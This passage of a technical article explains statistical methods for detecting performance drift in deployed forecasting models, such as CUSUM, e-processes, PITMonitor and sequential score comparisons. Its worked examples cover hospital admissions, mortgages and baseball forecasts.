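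A wrong baseline can instead cause too many alarms. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this type of detector to language models while they generated answers. In the first run, the baseline was set to 0.15, but the monitored quantity averaged 0.23 on healthy output, and the detector raised an alarm on 93 to 95 percent of all answers. After recalibration, the false-alarm rate was still about 20 percent, against a nominal 5 percent.

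A deployed classifier issues a different forecast for each case, so its probability p serves as the unchanged forecast. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* credits Steiner and colleagues with a version in which the changed forecast multiplies the odds of the event by a constant R, which gives a probability of Rp/(1 − p + Rp). With R = 2, an event adds 0.60 to the sum if p was 0.1 and 0.29 if p was 0.5.

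The CUSUM chart handles changes in difficulty better than a chart of average scores. In the hospital's busier season, the CUSUM still drifts down because the forecasts remain correct. However, it responds only to the kind of error that the changed forecast describes. In the hospital's concept shift, where every morning's true probability becomes 0.3, a sum with R = 2 rises by an average of 0.11 on quiet mornings and falls by an average of 0.20 on busy ones, so it drifts down overall and will probably miss the fault. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) develops a CUSUM for loss of calibration and applies it to an image classifier.

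### Fair bets and e-processes

Ramdas and colleagues explain the stricter guarantee through gambling. A gambler doubts the hypothesis that an event has probability 0.1. For each unit staked, a bet pays 4 if the event happens and 2/3 if it doesn't. The bet is fair under the hypothesis, because its expected payoff is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.

The gambler starts with one unit and stakes everything each day. The wealth is multiplied by p₁/p₀ if the event happens and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, so its logarithm is the changed forecast's total advantage in log score since day 1. In the ten-day example, the wealth falls to 0.44 by day 2 and reaches 33.7 on day 9.

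If the hypothesis is true, the wealth is unlikely ever to become large. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. No stopping rule can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so the expected final wealth is at most the starting 1 unit, and the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the hypothesis is true, an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5 percent chance of ever going off, no matter how often the operator checks the wealth.

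An e-process extends the idea to hypotheses that allow many distributions, such as "the expected Brier score is at most 0.14". It is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under each of those distributions, no matter when monitoring stops. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an alarm with a threshold of 1/α has a probability of at most α of ever going off.

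Bets can also produce a confidence sequence for an average score. To test whether scores between 0 and 1 have mean m, the gambler chooses λ before seeing each score Z, then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − m). If the mean is m, this factor averages 1. The operator runs this bet for every candidate m and, at each time, keeps the values of m for which the wealth is below 1/α. With probability at least 1 − α, the kept values include the true mean at all times.

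### E-detectors

A single e-process is slow to detect a change after a long stable period. If the event rate is 0.1 for 100 days, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls to about −22.6. If the rate then jumps to 0.4, the logarithm takes about 73 days just to return to zero.

Shin and colleagues avoid this loss by starting a new e-process at every observation. Their e-detectors combine these processes by taking either the largest value, as CUSUM does, or the sum, as an older method called Shiryaev–Roberts does. If Lₙ is the payoff of the nth bet, the two versions follow the recursions

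largest value: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

sum: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

The run-length guarantee follows from counting the gamblers' money. Each observation brings one new gambler with one unit, and fair bets don't increase the expected total. So when the monitor stops, the expected sum is at most the expected number of observations. If it stops when the sum reaches 1/α, the expected number of observations is at least 1/α. The largest value never exceeds the sum, so the same threshold gives the same guarantee when the monitor uses the largest value instead. For the CUSUM above, a threshold of ln 100 guarantees an average run length of at least 100 days.

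With the same threshold, the sum never raises an alarm later than the largest value does. In the ten-day example, the sum reaches 268 on day 9, when the largest value is 76. The largest value passes 100 only on day 10. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when nobody can calculate a tighter threshold for the CUSUM version.

These detectors don't need a full model of the data. Shin and colleagues tracked the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margin in each game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average before the change was −1 or lower. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James's return in 2014. The method also suits Brier scores, because they are bounded too.

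### Monitoring the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do no harm. They define harm as an increase in a model's expected loss, also called its risk. The running risk after t cases is the average of the expected losses from deployment to case t. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Score the model on labelled data from before deployment and compute an upper confidence bound U on its original risk.
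2. After each new case or batch, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ exceeds U + ε, where ε is the largest increase the operator will tolerate.

If each bound has an error probability of δ/2, the chance of ever raising an alarm while the running risk stays within the tolerance is at most δ. The target distribution may drift in any way, provided the cases are independent and the confidence sequence allows a changing mean. The loss must be bounded, which rules out the ordinary log score but not the Brier score or a log score with clipped forecasts.

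Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor with Brier scores on two overlapping classes of simulated data, whose proportions changed after deployment. They estimated the original risk from 1,000 cases and looked for a 10 percent relative increase. New cases arrived in batches of 50, up to 2,000, and they repeated each setting 250 times. Larger increases in risk took fewer cases to detect. Confidence bounds based on betting detected the most changes, because they take advantage of the scores' low variance.

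The estimate of the original risk also has sampling error, which makes the monitor less sensitive. In a companion experiment on misclassification, 1,000 original cases gave an upper bound about 0.025 above the estimated risk. With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor could not raise an alarm until the error rate had risen about 0.075 above the original estimate, even with unlimited new data.

Under this definition, an increase in entropy also counts as harm. The hospital's busier season adds 0.04 to the model's expected Brier score, so a monitor with a tolerance of 0.03 would eventually raise an alarm, although retraining wouldn't help.

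### Dilution and restarts

Like the crude model's yearly average, the running risk can hide a recent failure behind a long good record. Suppose a model has an expected Brier score of 0.09 for 10,000 cases, which then jumps to 0.33. This happens if the model keeps forecasting 0.1 after the event rate rises to 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, the running risk has to exceed 0.14. After m further cases it is

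(10,000 × 0.09 + 0.33m) / (10,000 + m),

which passes 0.14 only when m reaches about 2,630. Sampling error would delay the alarm further. The wait grows in proportion to the time in service, so a model with one case a day that failed after a year would need another 96 days. If a fault lasted for only 2,000 cases after the first 10,000, the running risk would never cross the line.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at every case and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. The test that starts at the change uses no scores from before it. However, the method no longer bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and instead guarantees that the average run length before one is at least 1/δ cases. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee is only 20 cases, so a useful restarted monitor needs a much smaller δ.

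A mixture of start times keeps the stricter guarantee. The monitor divides one unit of starting wealth among all possible start dates instead of adding a new unit at each date, so Ville's inequality applies to the total wealth. However, later start dates get tiny shares and need more evidence to reach the threshold.

The next table compares these choices for the same jump after 10,000 cases. Its last four rows assume that the original risk is known and the gambler uses the best fixed bet against a risk of 0.14. After the change, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by about 0.16 per case, so the delay is roughly the required growth divided by 0.16.

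| Monitor | False-alarm guarantee | Approximate delay (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Running risk since deployment | At most 5% ever | At least 2,630 |
| Restarts, threshold 20 | Average run of at least 20 cases | 19 |
| Restarts, threshold 10,000 | Average run of at least 10,000 cases | 57 |
| Mixture, shares 1/(s(s + 1)) for start s | At most 5% ever | 134 |
| Mixture, shares that shrink like 1/(s ln² s) | At most 5% ever | 106 |

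The monitor with the stricter guarantee needs about 50 to 80 more cases to detect this large jump than a restarted monitor with a run length of 10,000. Both methods detect it far sooner than waiting for the running risk to cross the line, but they also react to short bad stretches that the running risk would average away. An operator who doesn't want an alarm every difficult winter has to set the tolerance with winter scores in mind.

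### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, monitors PIT values instead of scores. His method, PITMonitor, tests whether their distribution stays the same, not whether it is uniform. A model that has always been biased therefore causes no alarm as long as its bias is stable. The method has four steps:

1. Rank each new PIT value among all values so far and convert the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment. If the PIT values are independent and share one distribution, these numbers are uniform.
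2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and bet that the next number will fall where earlier ones were most common. If a bin holds 2 percent of the past numbers, a new number in that bin pays 2.
3. Combine bets from all possible start dates, giving start date s a share of 1/(s(s + 1)).
4. Raise an alarm when the total wealth reaches 1/α.

The shares add up to 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The total follows the recursion Mₜ = eₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where eₜ is the latest payoff and wₜ is the share of the newest start date. The monitor therefore doesn't have to store a separate wealth for each start date.

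Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. A neural network forecast a normal distribution for each outcome. The other detectors came from River, an open-source library, and used its default settings. Delays are counted in cases and include only the streams where the detector found the change.

| Detector | False alarms before the change | Abrupt change detected | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, local |
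|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 2.9% | 16 | 172 | 656 |

ADWIN, which drops old data when the averages of two parts of its window differ, did better than PITMonitor on every measure in the table. Both detected the abrupt change in every stream where they hadn't already raised a false alarm, so their detection rates differ only because their false alarm rates do. PITMonitor's advantage is that its bound on false alarms holds for a stream that continues indefinitely. ADWIN has no such bound, and its 0.9 percent false alarm rate applies only to 2,500 stable cases in this simulation. KSWIN's short delay means little because it raised a false alarm in nearly every stream.

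PITMonitor took 1,919 cases to detect the local change, which at first affected only part of the input space and then spread in three stages. Its estimate of when the change happened was off by 1,839 cases on average, mostly because the estimate tended to fall at the last and strongest stage. For abrupt changes, the average error was only 1.2 cases.

The method also raises an alarm when calibration improves, because it responds to any change in the PIT distribution. Farran suggests inspecting the PIT histogram after an alarm to see which way calibration has changed. The guarantee also assumes that PIT values are independent and identically distributed while the model is stable. A seasonal bias would violate this assumption and could cause false alarms.

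For a yes-or-no classifier, the operator can draw a randomized PIT value uniformly between 0 and 1 − p if the event doesn't happen, and between 1 − p and 1 if it does. In the hospital's concept shift, the share of these values above 0.9 would rise from 10 to 18 percent, so PITMonitor could detect a fault that the doubled-odds CUSUM would probably miss.

### Rank-based tests and shifts at unknown times

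PITMonitor is a conformal test martingale, a type of test that ranks each new observation among earlier ones and bets that the ranks won't be uniform. The wealth from these bets measures the evidence of a change, and it can grow extremely fast. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using these tests to decide when to retrain a model. In one of its experiments, the wealth began rising sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

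In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found several weaknesses in the tests. If the data had already changed when monitoring began, the tests detected nothing, because they had no cases from before the change for comparison. The tests responded similarly to slow drifts whether or not the drifts made the model much less accurate. New cases also enter the reference set, so the changed data gradually come to look normal and the evidence of a change stops growing.

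One solution is to compare every new case with a fixed reference set from before deployment. The bets then need a penalty for the reference set's sampling error. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) studies such a method, which learns one bet size from all the data so far. During a stable period the best bet is zero, and every other bet loses money to the penalty. In simulations where the mean rose by one standard deviation, the method's median detection delay was 24 cases when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 stable cases.

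Liu and colleagues replace this with a mixture of start dates, using the slowly shrinking shares in the last row of the delay table. Each share stays in cash until its start date, so the share that starts just after the change has lost nothing. It is then split across all the fixed bets, and the winning bets come to hold most of its money. On the simulated data, the median delay increased by only 2.2 to 3.8 cases each time the stable period became e times as long.

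They also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty about each picture. With 1,000 reference pictures, the new method needed 51 corrupted pictures to raise an alarm after 8,000 clean ones, while the older method needed 245. This monitor needs no labels, but a change in uncertainty doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate.

Liu and colleagues prove that some growth in the delay is unavoidable. If a detector has at most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm, then for any large t there is a change date between t and 2t for which its expected delay is at least of the order of

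ln(t/α) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. This holds even for a detector that knows both distributions. The mixture's delay also grows with the logarithm of t, so no method with the same guarantee can grow more slowly. The bound on the mixture's delay assumes a single new distribution that moves the average rank by more than the penalty. A smaller shift may remain undetected.

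### Two monitors on one mortgage model

In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) ran monitors with both kinds of guarantee on models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, which raises the overall rate of early repayment but doesn't necessarily make the model worse at distinguishing borrowers who will repay early from those who won't. Xu therefore monitored the slope, which measures how strongly the outcome depends on the model's log-odds.

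The method uses only which loans were repaid early, given how many were. Suppose the model's log-odds for two loans differ by 2 and exactly one borrower repays early. With a slope of 1, the probability that the borrower with the higher forecast is the one who repaid is e²/(1 + e²) = 0.88. With a slope of 0.5, it is 0.73. The general level of repayments cancels out, so a refinancing wave can't be mistaken for a change in the slope.

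Xu used loan data from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, and kept the months from January 2016 to August 2025 for a final test. One monitor tested whether the slope had fallen below 0.646, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. It raised no alarm for either a model retrained every January or a model frozen in 2015. A second monitor, which restarted every month, tested for any change in the slope. It signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained model in August 2019.

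The two results are compatible. The frozen model's estimated slope over the test period was 0.760, so the slope may have changed without falling below the limit. The restarted monitor guarantees an average of only 20 months between false alarms, which is weak for a test of 116 months. However, when Xu simulated the same months with a constant slope of 0.759, the monitor raised a false alarm in only 1.6 to 4.1 percent of runs. A restarted monitor can raise far fewer false alarms than its guarantee allows, and simulating a stable model is a good way to estimate the actual rate.

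A separate monitor of the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. Xu's procedure for that kind of change is to adjust the model's baseline. It calls for a review of how the scores relate to the outcome only if there is evidence that the slope has fallen below its limit.

### Overlapping outcomes

Likelihood-based bets remain fair when outcomes depend on the past, as long as each forecast equals the true probability given everything known before the outcome. Rank-based tests need further assumptions, because dependence between observations can make the ranks predictable.

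Forecasts that overlap in time create such dependence. If a hospital forecasts the next seven days' total arrivals every morning, successive outcomes share six days, so one unusual day affects seven forecast errors in a row. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured the effect with 96-step forecasts, where neighbouring outcomes shared 95 steps. In simulations where nothing changed, a conformal test with a 5 percent false-alarm limit raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the outcomes were independent, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when they overlapped. Testing only every 96th forecast restored the 5 percent guarantee when the forecasting model was correct and fixed.

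The same paper found that a monitor watching a model's errors can miss a real change if the model continually updates itself, because the errors can return to normal within one forecast horizon. The errors of a frozen copy of the original model stayed high after the change. An operator can run such a copy in the background for a steadier signal, though its errors describe the old model and not the forecasts people are using.

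## Comparing two models across regimes

An operator who runs an updated model alongside a frozen copy of the old one, or tests a vendor's replacement alongside the current model, has two forecasts for every case. Scoring both forecasts on the same outcome y and subtracting gives a paired difference, S(p, y) − S(r, y), which is negative when forecast p did better than forecast r.

### What the subtraction removes

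Each expected score is the entropy term plus that forecast's divergence term. The entropy depends only on the true probability q, so it cancels, and the expected difference is the divergence of p minus the divergence of r. For the Brier score this is

(p − q)² − (r − q)² = (p − r)(p + r − 2q).

The forecast closer to the true probability therefore has the better expected score, however hard the event is to predict.

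Suppose one model always forecasts the true probability and another always forecasts 0.1 too high. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the first model's expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and the second's from 0.10 to 0.25. Either increase would look alarming alone, but the gap between the models stays at 0.01. Entropy also cancels from the difference between their expected log scores, but that difference shrinks from 0.037 to 0.020 because an error of 0.1 is relatively smaller when the true probability is 0.4.

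Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, similarly argues that economic forecasters share much of their information, so their losses may drift together without a stable mean. Subtracting one forecaster's loss from another's removes the shared part, so the difference can be stable even when neither loss is.

Some noise remains after the subtraction. The Brier difference has a standard deviation of 2|p − r|√(q(1 − q)), which in this example rises from 0.06 before the change to 0.098 after it. Distinguishing the gap of 0.01 from zero with a 95 percent interval therefore takes about 140 independent cases before the change and 370 after.

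### A pooled winner that is now losing

The difference between two models' scores can also change sign when the regime changes. The crude model from earlier forecasts 0.2 every day, while the true probability is 0.2 for 300 days and 0.6 for the next 65. A second model always forecasts 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.25 every day.

| Period | Crude model | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–300 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
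| Days 301–365 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Whole year | 0.203 | 0.25 | −0.047 |

The crude model has the better score over the year, although it now scores much worse than a forecast that contains no information. It is better only while the true probability is below 0.35, the midpoint of the two models' forecasts. If the new regime continues, the pooled difference between their scores won't change sign until day 480.

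### Five tests and their hypotheses

Several tests can show whether a difference in the two models' scores is larger than chance would explain, but they test different hypotheses. Diebold and Mariano (1995) published the best-known test, and Giacomini and White (2006) and Giacomini and Rossi (2010) published later ones. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, and Choe and Ramdas developed tests that remain valid when the operator checks the results every day.

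| Test | Hypothesis under test | Main assumptions | Valid with daily checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold and Mariano | The mean difference is zero | The difference has a constant mean, a constant variance and stable autocorrelation | No |
| Giacomini and White | Given past information, the expected difference is zero at every time | Dependence fades with time, and each model uses a limited window of past data | No |
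| Giacomini and Rossi | The expected difference is zero in every rolling window | The window is a fixed share of the record, and the noise is stable | No |
| Henzi and Ziegel | One model is at least as good as the other at every time | Outcomes are yes or no | Yes |
| Choe and Ramdas | One model has never been better than the other on average so far | Score differences are bounded | Yes |

The Diebold–Mariano statistic is the average difference between the two models' losses, divided by its standard error. If the assumptions hold and the true mean difference is zero, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The standard error has to allow for correlation between neighbouring days. The test uses only the recorded losses, so an evaluator can apply it to a vendor's model without knowing how that model works.

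In the crude model's year, the statistic is about −3.4 with an ordinary standard error and about −2.7 with a common correction for correlation over five days. Both are strong evidence for the model that is now worse. The arithmetic is correct, but the test assumes that the difference has a constant mean, and here the mean changed. Diebold accepts that this assumption is never exactly true, and recommends plotting the difference and testing it for trends and breaks. He adds that the assumption may still hold if breaks recur in a stable pattern. Pooling several full years of ordinary winters and summers is therefore easier to defend than pooling across a lasting change.

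### Differences that depend on the day

Two models can have the same average score even though each does better on different days. Suppose half of the hospital's mornings are quiet, with a true probability of 0.1, and half are busy, with a true probability of 0.5. One model forecasts 0.1 on quiet mornings and 0.3 on busy ones, and the other forecasts 0.3 and 0.5. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.19, so there is no difference in average score for the Diebold–Mariano test to detect. Using the better model for each type of morning would lower the expected score to 0.17.

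The Giacomini–White test can detect this kind of difference. The evaluator multiplies each day's score difference by something known beforehand, such as an indicator for busy mornings, and tests whether the products average zero. Henzi and Ziegel warn that the choice of multipliers is delicate because it can affect the test's validity in small samples. They also cite work by Zhu and Timmermann suggesting that two real forecasts almost never have exactly equal conditional accuracy. If so, a rejection is unsurprising, and the useful information is which model is better on which days.

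The Giacomini–Rossi fluctuation test detects differences between two models' scores that change over time. It computes the average difference in a rolling window, divides it by its standard error, and compares the largest absolute value with a threshold that accounts for checking many windows. In the crude model's year, the last 60-day window has an expected average difference of +0.15, about 4.4 standard errors above zero, even though the yearly average is negative.

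Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, point out that the fluctuation test can miss short episodes because its window covers a fixed share of the record. They propose a version whose window covers a smaller share as the record grows. The shorter windows also make errors from fitting the models negligible in large samples, which helps when a vendor keeps its fitting method secret.

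One study applied the tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers United States output, housing starts, inflation and unemployment. The professionals mostly beat simple statistical forecasts in recessions and did about equally well in calmer times. Averaging over the full sample can easily hide this advantage, even though recessions may be when good forecasts are most useful.

Changing noise is another problem for the original fluctuation test. For yes-or-no outcomes with event rate q, if the gap between the two forecasts stays the same, the variance of the Brier difference is proportional to q(1 − q). It therefore rises by a factor of 2.7 when the event rate goes from 0.1 to 0.4. An operator could mistake the noisier differences for a change in which model is better. Demetrescu and colleagues also provide a correction for this.

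### Better at every time or better on average

The three older tests are designed to be run once, so they raise too many false alarms when an operator repeats them. Choe and Ramdas found that repeated Diebold–Mariano and Giacomini–White tests exceeded a 5 percent error rate after roughly 100 and 1,000 rounds.

Henzi and Ziegel instead bet against the hypothesis that the current model is at least as good as a challenger at every time. For the crude model, the hypothesis is that the event's probability never exceeds 0.35, the midpoint between the two forecasts. In their case study, they set the betting probability three quarters of the way from the current forecast to the challenger's, which is 0.425 here. The wealth is multiplied by 0.425/0.35 = 1.21 after an event and by 0.575/0.65 = 0.88 after a day without one. If it reaches 20, the operator can reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

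At a true probability of 0.6, the wealth takes about 44 days to grow from 1 to 20. If betting began on day 1, losses during the stable period would delay reaching 20 until about 308 days after the jump.

A rejection shows only that the challenger was better at some time. Choe and Ramdas give an extreme example of a forecaster who is better by 0.1 every Sunday and worse by 1 on the other six days. A powerful test will reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, even though the forecaster is worse by 0.84 on average. Henzi and Ziegel therefore recommend their test for comparing a new method with an established benchmark, where being better in some situations is a minimal requirement.

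Real data can give strong evidence that one model is sometimes better than another, but little evidence that it is better on average. Henzi and Ziegel compared methods for turning weather simulations into rain probabilities at four European airports, and Choe and Ramdas reanalysed the same forecasts. On a scale where 1 means no evidence, the evidence that isotonic distributional regression, a flexible method, was sometimes better than a simplified logistic model for next-day rain in Frankfurt exceeded 100. The evidence that it was better on average was only 1.3.

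### A confidence sequence for the average difference

Choe and Ramdas compute their confidence sequence for the average expected difference so far in three steps:

1. After each outcome, subtract the two scores and update the average difference.
2. Before the next outcome, use the current average as a guess for the next difference. When the outcome arrives, add the squared error of that guess to a running total V.
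3. Report the average difference plus or minus u(V)/t, where t is the number of cases so far and u is a boundary fixed in advance.

The boundary comes from the same betting argument as other confidence sequences. For large V it grows like √(V ln V), slightly faster than the √V boundary for a single look, so the interval is wider than an ordinary one. But the interval adapts to the noise. If the two models make nearly the same forecasts, their differences are small, V grows slowly and the interval is narrow.

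The sequence remains valid when the better model changes. In one simulation with 10,000 rounds and several abrupt changes, one forecaster had the better average score between rounds 2,000 and 6,000, and the other had it later. The evidence for the early leader grew large and then fell back below 1. An operator who stopped monitoring at round 6,000 would have kept the wrong model. A rejection at that time would have been correct about the average so far, but it would not have ruled out a later reversal.

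### Ten years of baseball forecasts

Choe and Ramdas applied the method to all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They compared probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those derived from bookmakers' closing odds. They also tested three simple methods: always forecasting 0.5, using each team's winning percentage, and K29, an algorithm that aims for calibrated forecasts. The table shows how much worse each forecaster's average Brier score was than that of the odds.

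| Forecaster | Excess Brier score over the betting odds, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0006 to 0.0027 |
| Team winning percentage | 0.0060 to 0.0098 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.0071 to 0.0112 |
| K29 | 0.0091 to 0.0139 |

The betting odds predicted baseball games better than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts did, and the e-process measuring the evidence for this reached 2,979. The estimated gap in Brier score was small, about 0.0016. But the odds were only about 0.009 better than always forecasting 0.5, so FiveThirtyEight's improvement over that baseline was nearly a fifth smaller. Because baseball games are hard to predict, a gap that is tiny relative to a Brier score of 0.24 can be a large part of the possible improvement.

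The study also shows how much data it takes to detect a small gap. A hospital with one case a day would need 69 years to collect as many outcomes. The interval describes the ten-year average, so it doesn't establish that the odds were better in 2019 or in the playoffs. Choe and Ramdas leave comparisons by team and by part of the season to future work.

### Comparing models within a regime

Because the method also works in predictable windows, the operator can compare the models separately in each regime that is recognizable before the outcomes are known, such as busy mornings, winter months or the days after an alarm. The days don't have to be consecutive, so this winter's cases can be pooled with last winter's, leaving out the summer in between. The operator can use a 98.75 percent confidence sequence for each of four regimes to get intervals that all hold simultaneously at the 95 percent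 level.

Henzi and Ziegel allow the same kind of selection and argue that having to choose the days in advance is a minor restriction in practice. Knowing that one model is better under some condition is useful only if the operator can recognize that condition when choosing a forecast.

Suppose an alarm goes off on day 320 of the crude model's year. If the operator starts a new comparison on day 321, Henzi and Ziegel's bet no longer includes the losses from the old regime, and its wealth is expected to reach about 20 by day 365. A comparison that started on day 1 would need until about day 608 to reach the same level.

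Forecasts made several days ahead are harder to compare because their outcomes arrive late and overlap. Choe and Ramdas split the record into interleaved series. For three-day forecasts, one series covers days 1, 4, 7 and so on, and two more cover the days in between. They provide tests for this case but no tight confidence sequence.

### Stopping when one model is ahead

Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, treat the comparison as a choice between two methods, neither of which is the default. Their procedure adapts a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps the running product

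C = exp(sum of [score of method Q − score of method P]).

The evaluator chooses Q if C falls to a lower limit, chooses P if C rises to an upper limit, and otherwise waits for another case. With the log score, C is the likelihood ratio of P to Q, as in Wald's test. With limits of 1/9 and 9, the chance of choosing the worse method is at most 1/9 if one method is better throughout and certain other conditions hold.

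For other scores, the evaluator may have to multiply the sum by a factor ω before taking the exponential. If ω is too large, chance differences count as too much evidence, and the largest safe value depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Frazier and Poskitt suggest checking that several values of ω behave similarly and averaging the results. Their experiments use 1/4, 1/2 and 1. This check is a weaker safeguard than Choe and Ramdas's boundary, which requires only that the differences are bounded.

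Frazier and Poskitt compared a version of their sequential procedure with the Diebold–Mariano test in 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. Their procedure used the last 100 observations, and the Diebold–Mariano test used 500. In one setting, the benchmark was a random walk, but the data tended to return to a mean. Under squared error, the sequential procedure chose the better model in 95 percent of datasets and the Diebold–Mariano test in 81 percent. When the random walk was correct, the sequential procedure wrongly rejected it in 1 percent of datasets and the Diebold–Mariano test in 0.3 percent. In a test of combined forecasts, the sequential procedure chose the better method in 47 percent of datasets and the Diebold–Mariano test in 46 percent.

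None of these simulations included a reversal. In the crude model's year, with limits of 1/9 and 9 and ω = 1, the procedure would typically choose the crude model after about 24 days and stop. That choice would be correct for the next nine months and then wrong. If restarted on day 321, the procedure would typically choose the rival after about 15 days. A deployed model therefore needs a rule for reopening the comparison, such as an alarm or a fixed review date.

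### Which model should run now

The operator needs the expected difference between the two models' scores on the next cases, and no test of past scores can provide it without an assumption about the future. Choe and Ramdas say that their method shows which forecaster has done better so far, and they leave it to the user to decide whether to extend that result to the future. In practice, this mostly means deciding which past days resemble the coming ones.

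The most relevant comparison between two models is their average paired score difference over the past days most like the ones ahead. After an abrupt change, those are the days since the alarm. If the difference drifts, an adaptive window applied to the paired differences can set how far back the average goes. If winter is coming, earlier winters may be more relevant than last month. A confidence sequence around the average then shows how much of the apparent lead could be noise, as long as the operator chose the days without using their outcomes.

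The evidence needed to switch models depends on how much work the switch takes. If both models are already running and switching takes no extra work, the operator should use the one with the better average score, even if the interval for the difference includes zero. Waiting for a significant result would favour the current model only because it was in use first. If a switch means retraining staff or repeating a safety review, the likely improvement has to be large enough to justify that work.

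By day 365 in the example, the comparison that began on day 321 has an expected difference of +0.15 in the rival's favour, with an ordinary 95 percent margin of about ±0.09. The rival should replace the crude model, although a recalibrated model that forecast 0.6 would be slightly better still, with an expected score of 0.24 compared with the rival's 0.25.

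## Scoring when labels are late, scarce or changed by the model

Brier and log scores need an outcome for every forecast, but a deployed model may run for weeks before any outcomes arrive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives medical diagnosis and credit scoring as examples of predictions whose labels can't be obtained immediately. Other labels stay missing because an expert has to produce each one. Sometimes the outcome arrives on time, but people have changed it by acting on the forecast.

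### Late labels

Suppose a hospital discharges one patient a day, and a model correctly gives each a probability of 0.2 of returning within 30 days. The expected Brier score is 0.16. As in the earlier readmission example, the hospital records a return at once but must wait 30 days to confirm that a patient did not return. Every label available for the newest 30 days of discharges is therefore a return, which scores 0.64.

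If returns happen at an even pace over the 30 days, a 60-day window contains 30 older patients with complete labels, about 6 of whom returned, and 30 newer patients, about 3 of whom have a labelled return so far. The average score over the labelled cases is about 0.20, which makes the model look worse than it is. Some software instead counts a patient as "no return" until a return appears. The average score for the newest 30 days is then about 0.10, which makes the model look better than it is.

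Waiting until all outcomes are due removes both errors but leaves the newest 30 days without a score. In the earlier example, where the hospital model's expected Brier score rises by 0.001 a day, a 30-day delay adds 0.030 to the bias of every window. The best window shrinks from 42 days to about 29, because lengthening the window adds more error when the average is already out of date. The root mean squared error at the best window length rises from 0.036 to 0.056.

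An operator can get an earlier signal if the model also forecasts an outcome that is known sooner, such as a return within seven days. Those forecasts can be scored after a week, but their scores don't test the forecasts of later returns.

### A few true labels

When labelling is expensive, the operator can label a random sample of cases. The sample's average score is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the model's average score over all cases. The sample has to be random because reviewers who pick cases that look suspicious will probably find worse scores than the model usually gets.

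Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the noise with synthetic labels, which are another model's guesses at the outcomes. In its simplest form, their estimate takes four steps:

1. Have the labelling model guess the outcome of every case.
2. Score the deployed model on the cases without true labels, as if the guesses were correct.
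3. Score the deployed model twice on the cases with true labels, once against the true labels and once against the guesses. The average difference is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the average from step 2.

Suppose 1,500 unlabelled cases have an average Brier score of 0.14 against the guesses. Another 100 cases average 0.18 against their true labels and 0.15 against the guesses. The estimate is 0.14 + (0.18 − 0.15) = 0.17.

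Let R be the expected score against true labels and A the expected score against the guesses. Step 2 estimates A and step 3 estimates R − A, so A cancels in the sum, however poor the guesses are. The result is an unbiased estimate of R, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Late labels break this condition, because a correction from last month's cases measures how wrong the guesses were last month.

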